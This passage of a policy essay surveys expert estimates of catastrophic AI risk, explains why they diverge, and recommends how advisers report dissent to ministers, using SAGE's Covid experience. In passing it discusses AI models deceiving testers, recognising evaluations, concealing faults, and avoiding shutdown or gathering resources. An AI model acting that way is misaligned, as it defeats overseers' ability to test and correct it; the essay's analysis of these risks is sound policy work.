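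A review does little good if nobody has to act on it. Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic said the government was making poor use of its behavioural scientists, and Hallett found that the same problem existed in 2020. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working too separately. For emergency exercises, Module 1 set deadlines of three months for publishing the findings and six months for publishing a plan that names who will do what. Governments could apply the same deadlines to serious AI incidents, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

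## How far do experts disagree about advanced AI risk, and why?

Experts' estimates of the danger from advanced AI range from almost zero to near-certain extinction. They differ partly because experts are answering different questions. In one study available in summer 2026, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at about one in five, and in another they put it at one in a hundred or less. The first study counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, while the second counted only the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

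### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The lower figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June answers. Panellists estimated the chance of a disaster, directly caused by AI, that kills more than one in ten of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and at 1% and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

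The same panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%.

The higher figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the average chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception,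 weapons development and hacking, at 21.5%. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks on the list.

The definitions account for much of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it. LEAP's experts also said that if the smaller disaster happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 for an event that needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability to a single category of risk with a far higher threshold for deaths. Their panel could also count damage that has no price, and they reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. Their experts may also have been more worried.

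*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed beliefs instead of probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. In the same survey, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

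People who thought they could always switch an AI off also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals. Field calls this combination the "controllable tool" view, and the opposite cluster is the "uncontrollable agent" view. These clusters are only tendencies, since the average answer to most of the disputed statements was close to neutral.

### Earlier surveys, and how their forecasts fared

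The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. One group of respondents estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. On a related question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although respondents in 2023 expected AI to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents in 2022 had.

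In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued with each other and revised their forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, gives the forecasts for a catastrophe of the same size as the one used in LEAP.

| Survey | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
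| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | AI researchers 5% |
| Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |
| The same tournament, reported by Grace and colleagues | Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |

The tournament's forecasts of AI progress were much too low. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

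Later forecasters have also had trouble predicting AI's progress in mathematics. The AI Impacts respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81% or more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, after finding the proof with the company's AI model.

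Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were close to the results on most tests, though forecasters underestimated the result on a test of hacking ability by 20 percentage points.

None of this shows that the same people underestimated the danger. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but we can't infer from it whether the resulting systems will be controllable. Before ChatGPT existed, the tournament's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, LEAP's experts put it at 10%, even when told to assume rapid progress. Because the two panels had different members, the figures don't show that expert estimates are falling, but they don't suggest a large rise either.

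### How far to trust the surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce its survey's headline result, which answers the usual complaint that worried people are more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. The 15% who answered could still differ in other ways from the 85% who did not.

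Other samples are easier to doubt. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public debate on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The 2025 survey included only about ten safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, so their average answers tell us little about safety researchers in general.

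Wording can change the answers even in a well-run survey. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another how likely this was to happen specifically because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet 51% of the second group gave it at least a 10% chance, while 47% of the first group gave the broader outcome at least that chance. Respondents also gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047 but at all *occupations* only by 2116, though hardly anyone can have a reason to think those events are 69 years apart.

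Even a survey's organisers can misreport the answers to a complicated question. LEAP once asked its panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected this after readers objected.

It is also unclear whom to survey. Machine-learning researchers know how models work, but only about one in ten respondents to the AI Impacts survey had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their training also doesn't cover how a regulator or an army would behave. People who have studied loss of control for years know the arguments better, but many chose the subject because they were already worried.

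Lists of famous people's estimates are worse evidence than any of these surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%. Many people on these lists never said what period they meant, or whether "doom" meant extinction or something less severe.

### Why experts disagree

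Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Only 21% of the sample knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both would help it reach the goal. People who knew the idea were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation may also run the other way, with worried people reading more about safety. When Field gave the participants a short text about AI risk, their opinions barely changed. Most of the disagreement must have other causes.

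Some of the disagreement was about what present systems can do, and the evidence of 2026 has narrowed this part the most. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models lack the reasoning ability needed to produce new knowledge, which is very hard to maintain after the Riemann proof. Only 27% of the sample thought that existing methods could produce AI that does research better than the best human scientists, and a new survey would probably find more. Experts still disagree about what the models' behaviour means. For example, they dispute whether a model that deceives its testers has a goal of its own or is imitating its training text.

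Views about the pace of progress have also moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about AI's effect on society by 2040. On a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. These forecasts may still be too slow. In April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

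Experts remain very uncertain about the longer term. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outdo a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert thinks it is equally likely to come before or after 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

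In 2026 it was still unclear whether training can make much more capable models safe. A model that behaves well in tests may have learned the aims its developer intended, or only how to behave in tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise tests more often, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Optimists expect developers to get better at finding and correcting faults with each new model. Pessimists doubt that this experience will carry over to a system that understands its situation better than its testers do. Experiments on today's models can provide relevant evidence, but they can't settle this disagreement.

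Expectations about how institutions will respond matter about as much. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to assume that governments and companies take cost-effective measures, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the one for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) fell from about 17% to 9%. In LEAP, some forecasters gave low odds of a huge catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shows that a government can act quickly against a particular model. But it acted after the models were released, and one order does not show that governments would keep up a costly restriction for years.

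Experts are no closer to agreeing on definitions. The 2026 publications put the threshold for a disaster at 50 deaths, a million, and more than 800 million. This is the easiest disagreement to fix, because a government can give all its advisers the same definition and the same date.

Evidence cannot remove the disagreement over values. Two researchers may both accept the 2023 survey's median estimates of a 10% chance of an extremely good long-run outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. One may still want to slow down because extinction is irreversible, and the other to speed up because people are dying now of diseases that AI might cure. In that survey, 35% of respondents wanted slower progress, 39% wanted faster progress, and 27% liked the current speed.

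### The main positions

Some experts think that people will probably lose control of AI unless governments take drastic action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the problem for more than two decades, puts the chance of doom above 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%. Their argument starts with developers' aim of building systems that outperform people at almost everything. Training rewards what a developer can measure, which may differ from what the developer wants. If instrumental convergence is right, a system with even slightly wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. A company that stopped to solve this would fall behind its competitors, and nobody could learn from a failure that disempowered everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore calls for every relevant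 company and government to coordinate to halt the race.

Some current or former staff of frontier developers also give high figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

The weakest step is from capability to power-seeking. In the 2023 survey, researchers considered eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance. The proposal for a halt also overstates its support. It describes a broad consensus that misaligned AI is a significant threat, but cites the finding that only 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Still, someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction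 could reasonably think that high enough to justify a halt.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a new AI capability has little effect until organisations adopt it, and that they adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This delay leaves time for audits, liability law, security engineering and the other controls that already govern risky technologies. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict AI to a few trusted organisations, because restricting it would concentrate power.

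This view is stronger than the belief that somebody can always switch an AI off. The rapid progress of 2026 does not refute it, because it concerns how quickly society adopts AI. It is less convincing about risks that don't depend on wide adoption. For example, a single group with a model that finds security flaws can attack a hospital that has never bought any AI.

Other critics hold that present harms deserve priority. The best-known are Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, they and their co-authors replied that it focused on imagined future risks and neglected the exploitation of workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies. These harms have identifiable victims and known remedies, such as making companies disclose their training data.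 Talk of rogue machines can also distract from the people who decide to build and deploy them.

Many AI researchers share these concerns. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. These harms may still not deserve priority, because a certain but limited harm may matter less than an unlikely one that kills millions. But the two agendas often call for the same measures. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would help with both discrimination and loss of control.

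### Can extinction probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can base a probability on thousands of past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from tested laws. Nobody has a record of similar extinctions or a tested theory of how advanced AI will behave, so an estimate such as 10% rests on personal judgement, even though it looks like a measurement. Good forecasters can normally prove their judgement over many questions, but nobody can build up a track record on human extinction.

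Estimates of the risk differ widely between groups, and answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to work on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave answers nearly a million times apart, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

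AI Impacts makes two replies. The first is that even poor estimates disprove the claim, which politicians used to hear, that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. This is right, but a simple count of worried researchers would disprove it equally well. The second and stronger reply is that ministers cannot avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI unregulated is betting that the risk is small, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. Still, AI Impacts advises treating the figures as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study.

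How useful these rough estimates are to a minister depends on the decision. Testing new models before release costs little compared with even a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, so the sceptics' estimate supports it. A worldwide halt would cost a great deal and might delay large benefits, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 0.12% or 20%. A fixed cut-off is a bad way to use these estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable, but they warn that a small change in their definitions could move a risk across that line.

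Governments can also plan without an agreed probability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision-making, in which analysts test a policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. A plan for shutting down a dangerous model might work if one company runs the model in one country, but fail if copies are already abroad. Officials can find and start fixing that weakness while their advisers still disagree about the odds. But someone must decide which futures are plausible enough to test, and people who put the risk at 0.12% are likely to choose different futures from people who put it at 20%.

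## How should advisers report disagreement to ministers?

Experts who disagree about a danger can give a minister one agreed summary, separate opinions, or something in between. The choice affects policy because ministers rarely hear the experts argue and may not know they disagree unless somebody writes it down. SAGE gave ministers agreed summaries, known as consensus statements, throughout the Covid-19 pandemic.

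### How SAGE wrote its minutes

After each SAGE meeting, staff in the Government Office for Science drafted minutes setting out the scientists' conclusions. The two chairs, Vallance and Whitty, approved the minutes, and the staff sent them across government as SAGE's official written advice.

The format dates from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In her July 2010 review, Deirdre Hine recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Several groups had advised the government, including SAGE and the standing committee on vaccination, and a single statement would spare ministers from reconciling the groups' advice themselves.

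Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that consensus was not supposed to mean compromise. If half a group expects 100 deaths a day and the other half expects 1,000, a compromise would be 550, which nobody believes. An honest consensus statement would be that deaths will rise and that the group disagrees about how far. Whitty said the aim was to give a central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it.

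Hallett found that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, and that only some included a rating of how certain the scientists were of a conclusion. Whitty said that SAGE should have stated from the beginning whether its confidence was high or low.

Reaching agreement also delayed the advice, by two days at most in the estimate of Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup. Hallett thought the delay worthwhile for a view that several disciplines had worked out together. Two days can matter in an epidemic, but most advice on AI is less urgent. The American testing scheme, for example, allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, so the testers could spend two of them agreeing on their findings.

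### Do ministers need to see the minority view?

The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse thought SAGE in effect reported the majority view. He told the Inquiry that it put "too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views". He argued that when ministers see only one view, they also see too few options, which steers policy in one direction whether or not anyone intends it.

Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer during the pandemic, defended giving ministers a single collective view. If the chief advisers gave a prime minister a range of opinions, he said, "they would simply ask them which one they ought to listen to". The prime minister would then be relying on one person's opinion instead of a view that many experts had discussed and tested.

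Van-Tam is probably right about a bare list of opinions. Vallance wrote in his diary in June 2020 that Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and a prime minister who struggled with those ideas could hardly judge between epidemiologists. But one agreed summary with a short note of dissent would meet Woolhouse's objection and still provide a central view. Under the consensus format, the chairs and officials who write the minutes still choose between experts, and ministers cannot see them do it.

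Whitty accepted that the format had a potential weakness, but pointed out that ministers could learn about the range of opinion in other ways. He and Vallance described it in oral briefings, and departments sent officials to observe the meetings. The briefings helped only ministers who attended one or received a good account of it, and Hallett was not sure that the observers felt able to challenge the minutes. She also advises ministers always to go to the formal documents for an authoritative statement of the advice, but SAGE's formal documents left out the dissent.

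The Scottish and Welsh governments' Covid-19 advisers did state in their written advice when they had no consensus. This shows that a group can record disagreement during an emergency, but not that doing so leads ministers to make better decisions. Some ministers may not read the advice. Hallett found no evidence that politicians in Northern Ireland had ever asked for SAGE's papers.

Hallett concluded that the consensus format had, on balance, been effective, and that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. She wants future minutes to include the group's level of confidence, the reasons for any uncertainty, and a range of options for ministers. The range of options would address Woolhouse's worry about narrow choices. But her changes do not expressly require a note of dissent, so a group could adopt them all and still leave out a well-argued minority view.

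### Ranges and confidence ratings

The simplest addition to an agreed summary is a range, such as "between 2% and 10%". Advisers sometimes avoid ranges because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning about uncertainty reduced it more. The participants were members of the public, not ministers, but the result suggests that advisers worry too much about losing trust.

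A range is useful only if the reader knows what it measures. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that forecasts of AI's economic effect "span an order of magnitude". The lowest is a rise of under 1% in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. The middle forecasts put gross domestic product 5–7% higher, and the highest is a scenario in which output rises tenfold. These are three different quantities, and the last assumes full automation. The report's text also gives a survey's median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but the footnote gives the same figure as productivity growth from all sources. A finance minister would need to know which it is, because productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI.

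Words such as "likely" are riskier than numbers because they can hide disagreement about how probable an event is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties each word for likelihood to a numerical scale, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested the wording in 24 countries and found that people still read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. Advisers on AI should therefore put the number in the same sentence as the word, rather than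 in a glossary.

Advisers should also rate their confidence in an estimate separately from the probability itself. A statistician can give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads with high confidence. An AI researcher may give a catastrophe a 5% chance with very low confidence, and a minister should expect that figure to change as evidence comes in. Experts can also agree when the evidence is weak. SAGE's participants were unanimous in March 2020 about a second peak, but they had very little data. Advisers should therefore report how strong the evidence is and, separately, how many of the experts accept the conclusion.

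### Written dissent and outside challenge

In a minority report, the experts who disagree explain why in their own words, next to the main text. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes a similar practice at the IPCC. IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. If they fail, they can set out alternative interpretations, and the IPCC attaches comments from dissenting authors or reviewers to its reports.

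American intelligence agencies also print dissents, as they did in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and gave its reasons in the document. The bureau was right, but the United States invaded anyway. A written dissent can't make a government listen, especially one that has largely made up its mind, but it lets people check afterwards who was right and why. SAGE's minutes rarely allow this.

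Minority reports can give a lone expert with a weak argument as much space as everyone else. A government can reduce this problem by limiting each dissent to a page and requiring dissenters to say how many members share their view and what evidence would change their minds.

Ministers can also hear dissent by asking outsiders to challenge the advice. On 20 September 2020, while ministers were deciding whether to tighten Covid restrictions, Boris Johnson held a "challenge" meeting with scientists who disagreed with the official advice, including Carl Heneghan of the University of Oxford and Sweden's Anders Tegnell. Johnson heard arguments he would not have found in SAGE's minutes, but a prime minister who arranges such a meeting can invite people whose conclusions he prefers.

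A standing challenge group would be harder to manipulate, because a government would appoint it before knowing which decision was coming and would have it review all major advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's proposal for regular red teams is similar. The group should include people who sincerely disagree with the official view, because Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that a sincere dissenter improved a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate. For AI, this means appointing both people who think the official view is complacent and people who think it is alarmist.

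### Testing the experts

All these methods leave open how much weight each expert should get. In structured elicitation, organisers collect judgements by a fixed procedure so that the most senior or talkative person doesn't dominate. One version is the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their survey and which normally gives every expert equal weight.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they do in a test. The experts answer extra questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. They give a middle estimate for each question and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer. Over 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside an expert's ranges, so an expert who misses ten is overconfident. The organisers combine this accuracy score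 with a score for how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can capture the answers by giving very wide ranges. They use the combined scores to weight the experts' answers to the real question, and give no weight to an expert who does badly enough on accuracy.

Scientists have used the method to advise officials about many hazards, including the volcano on Montserrat. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) re-examined 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy with narrowness of range. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on accuracy alone. The study was also not independent, because Cooke invented the method.

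Governments could use this method for AI questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how well the next model will do on a hacking test. It is much less suited to estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, weights based on the questions about AI progress would have favoured the experts, who also gave higher estimates of catastrophe, over the superforecasters. But someone who correctly predicts a result in a mathematics competition may have no special insight into whether people will lose control of AI.

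### Finding the question that divides the experts

Advisers can also ask opponents to look together for a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its adversarial collaboration, where the concerned and sceptical camps looked for questions that events would answer by 2030. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the camps. They mainly disagreed about how the world would change over many decades, which no test before 2030 can settle.

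This result disappointed the participants, but it is useful to ministers. A government that delays a decision until 2030 in the hope that the experts will agree by then will probably find that they still disagree.

A crux can be easier to find on narrower questions. The United Nations report cites an analysis of why economists and other forecasters disagree about AI's effect on the American economy. Most of the disagreement remained when everyone assumed the same rate of AI progress, so it was mainly about how labour markets would absorb the technology. Bengio and colleagues attribute economists' disagreement about jobs and wages partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Both explanations could be right, because the first covers growth up to 2030 and the second has no end date. A labour minister planning for the next four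 years would therefore gain more from commissioning research on how firms hire and retrain than from another forecast of AI capabilities.

### Five estimates and three averages

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. An official who wants a single number has at least three reasonable ways to get one. The mean is 15.2% and the median is 5%. The third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The official multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which is about 4%.

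The mean doesn't show that the two experts at 20% and 50% contribute 14 of its 15.2 percentage points, while the other three all answered 5% or less. The median doesn't show how worried the two highest are, since it would still be 5% if they had answered 6% and 7%. The third figure, the geometric mean of the odds, doesn't show that one of the five experts thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not. It is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

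| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The highest expert says 90%, not 50% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The lowest expert says one in a million, not one in a thousand | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| The expert at 5% drops out | 17.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% |

A minister who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean of their estimates. The median protects against one extreme answer. Methods based on odds have done well in forecasting contests. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that averaging on the odds scale and then making the result somewhat more extreme beat simpler averages on 69 geopolitical questions. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, but nobody can run the same test on catastrophes.

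The choice of averaging method can also decide policy without anyone noticing. Suppose a rule treats a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. The rule would require action if advisers reported the mean, but not if they reported either of the other two figures, so the official who picked the method would in effect have made the minister's decision.

A useful briefing note would give all five answers and explain them. If officials had interviewed the experts about their reasons, it might read like this:

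> We asked five experts how likely AI is to kill more than one in ten people by 2100 if governments add no new safeguards. They answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. We have low confidence in all these figures because nobody has a track record on such questions, and we have not averaged them. The experts mainly disagree about whether developers will find a dangerous fault in a model before the model can hide it. The three with lower estimates think developers will, but would worry more if a model concealed a fault through two rounds of independent testing. The other two would worry less if testers reliably found faults that a developer had planted. The AI Security Institute could run both tests within six months. Ministers could require tests before release, license the largest developers, or halt training above a set level of capability. The annex gives the cost of each option and its expected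 benefit if the risk is 0.1%, 5% or 50%.

A prime minister could read this in about a minute. If they asked which expert to believe, as Van-Tam feared they would, they would learn what the answer depends on and how to find out more. Real disagreements are seldom this tidy, as the Forecasting Research Institute found, and sometimes the adviser would have to report in the second paragraph that the experts could not find a test that would change their views.

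### How three AI assessments handle dissent

Three international documents published in 2026 show how assessments of AI handle disagreement in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* explains it best. Its 2024 interim edition, AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, already aimed to highlight areas where experts disagree. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss missing evidence in each section and describe four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They present both sides of the economists' debate about jobs and trace the disagreement to differing assumptions, much as Hallett wanted SAGE to do.

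They are less open about disagreement among themselves. They acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but a minister cannot tell from this whether a government's nominee or a developer objected to a finding and lost the argument.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most disagreement by not seeking agreement on policy. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, agreed on what safety researchers should study. This is a sensible way to get rivals to cooperate, because people who disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe can all want better tests for dangerous capabilities. The contributors report "a high level of expert agreement", but that is weak evidence of how serious the danger is. Many of them do safety research or work for organisations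 that fund it, and could be expected to agree that it matters. The document can help a research minister decide what to fund, but it is little help in deciding whether to restrict a model.

The UN Panel has the clearest duty to report disagreement, because its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and dissent. Its members present their preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. The wording is almost the same as in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an earlier UN advisory body, and readers can't tell from it which points anyone rejected. Yet Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two co-chairs, said at the launch that differences between the members were evident, although they had found a shared language in the science (Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026).

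The United Nations report lists subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs and how far it helps people make biological weapons. The Panel is less careful about loss of control. Its members write that this risk "grows significantly" as AI systems act more independently, but do not say how likely they think a disaster is or how far they disagree, even though ministers hear more conflicting claims on this question than on any other.

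Agreed wording can also leave things out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the UN Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, but the EU's AI Act still refers to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", but mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that the Panel was trying to be neutral but obscured the developers' responsibility, and that governments may copy this omission into their policies.

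The criticism is fair about the definition but too strong for the whole document. Elsewhere the Panel's members write that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. A legislature can also define AI without mentioning developers and then impose duties on them in the next clause. There is no evidence that the members dropped the reference to people to reach agreement, but readers cannot rule this out because the report doesn't show which alternatives the members considered or whether anyone objected.

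Several people worked on more than one of the three documents. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report, and Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both the report and the Singapore Consensus. Because of this overlap, a note of dissent in any of the three would be especially informative.

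In its next annual report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could print any member's objection beside the passage it concerns, with the number of members who share it. That report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The definition of AI and the likelihood of losing control of it would be good subjects to start with.

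## When should ministers defer to experts?

If five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, a minister will probably ask which of them to believe. Few ministers can assess the evidence themselves, because that means judging, for instance, whether a test was good enough to reveal what a model can do. They have to assess the experts instead. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem.

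Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. All five work less well for AI than for an established science, though some still help.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

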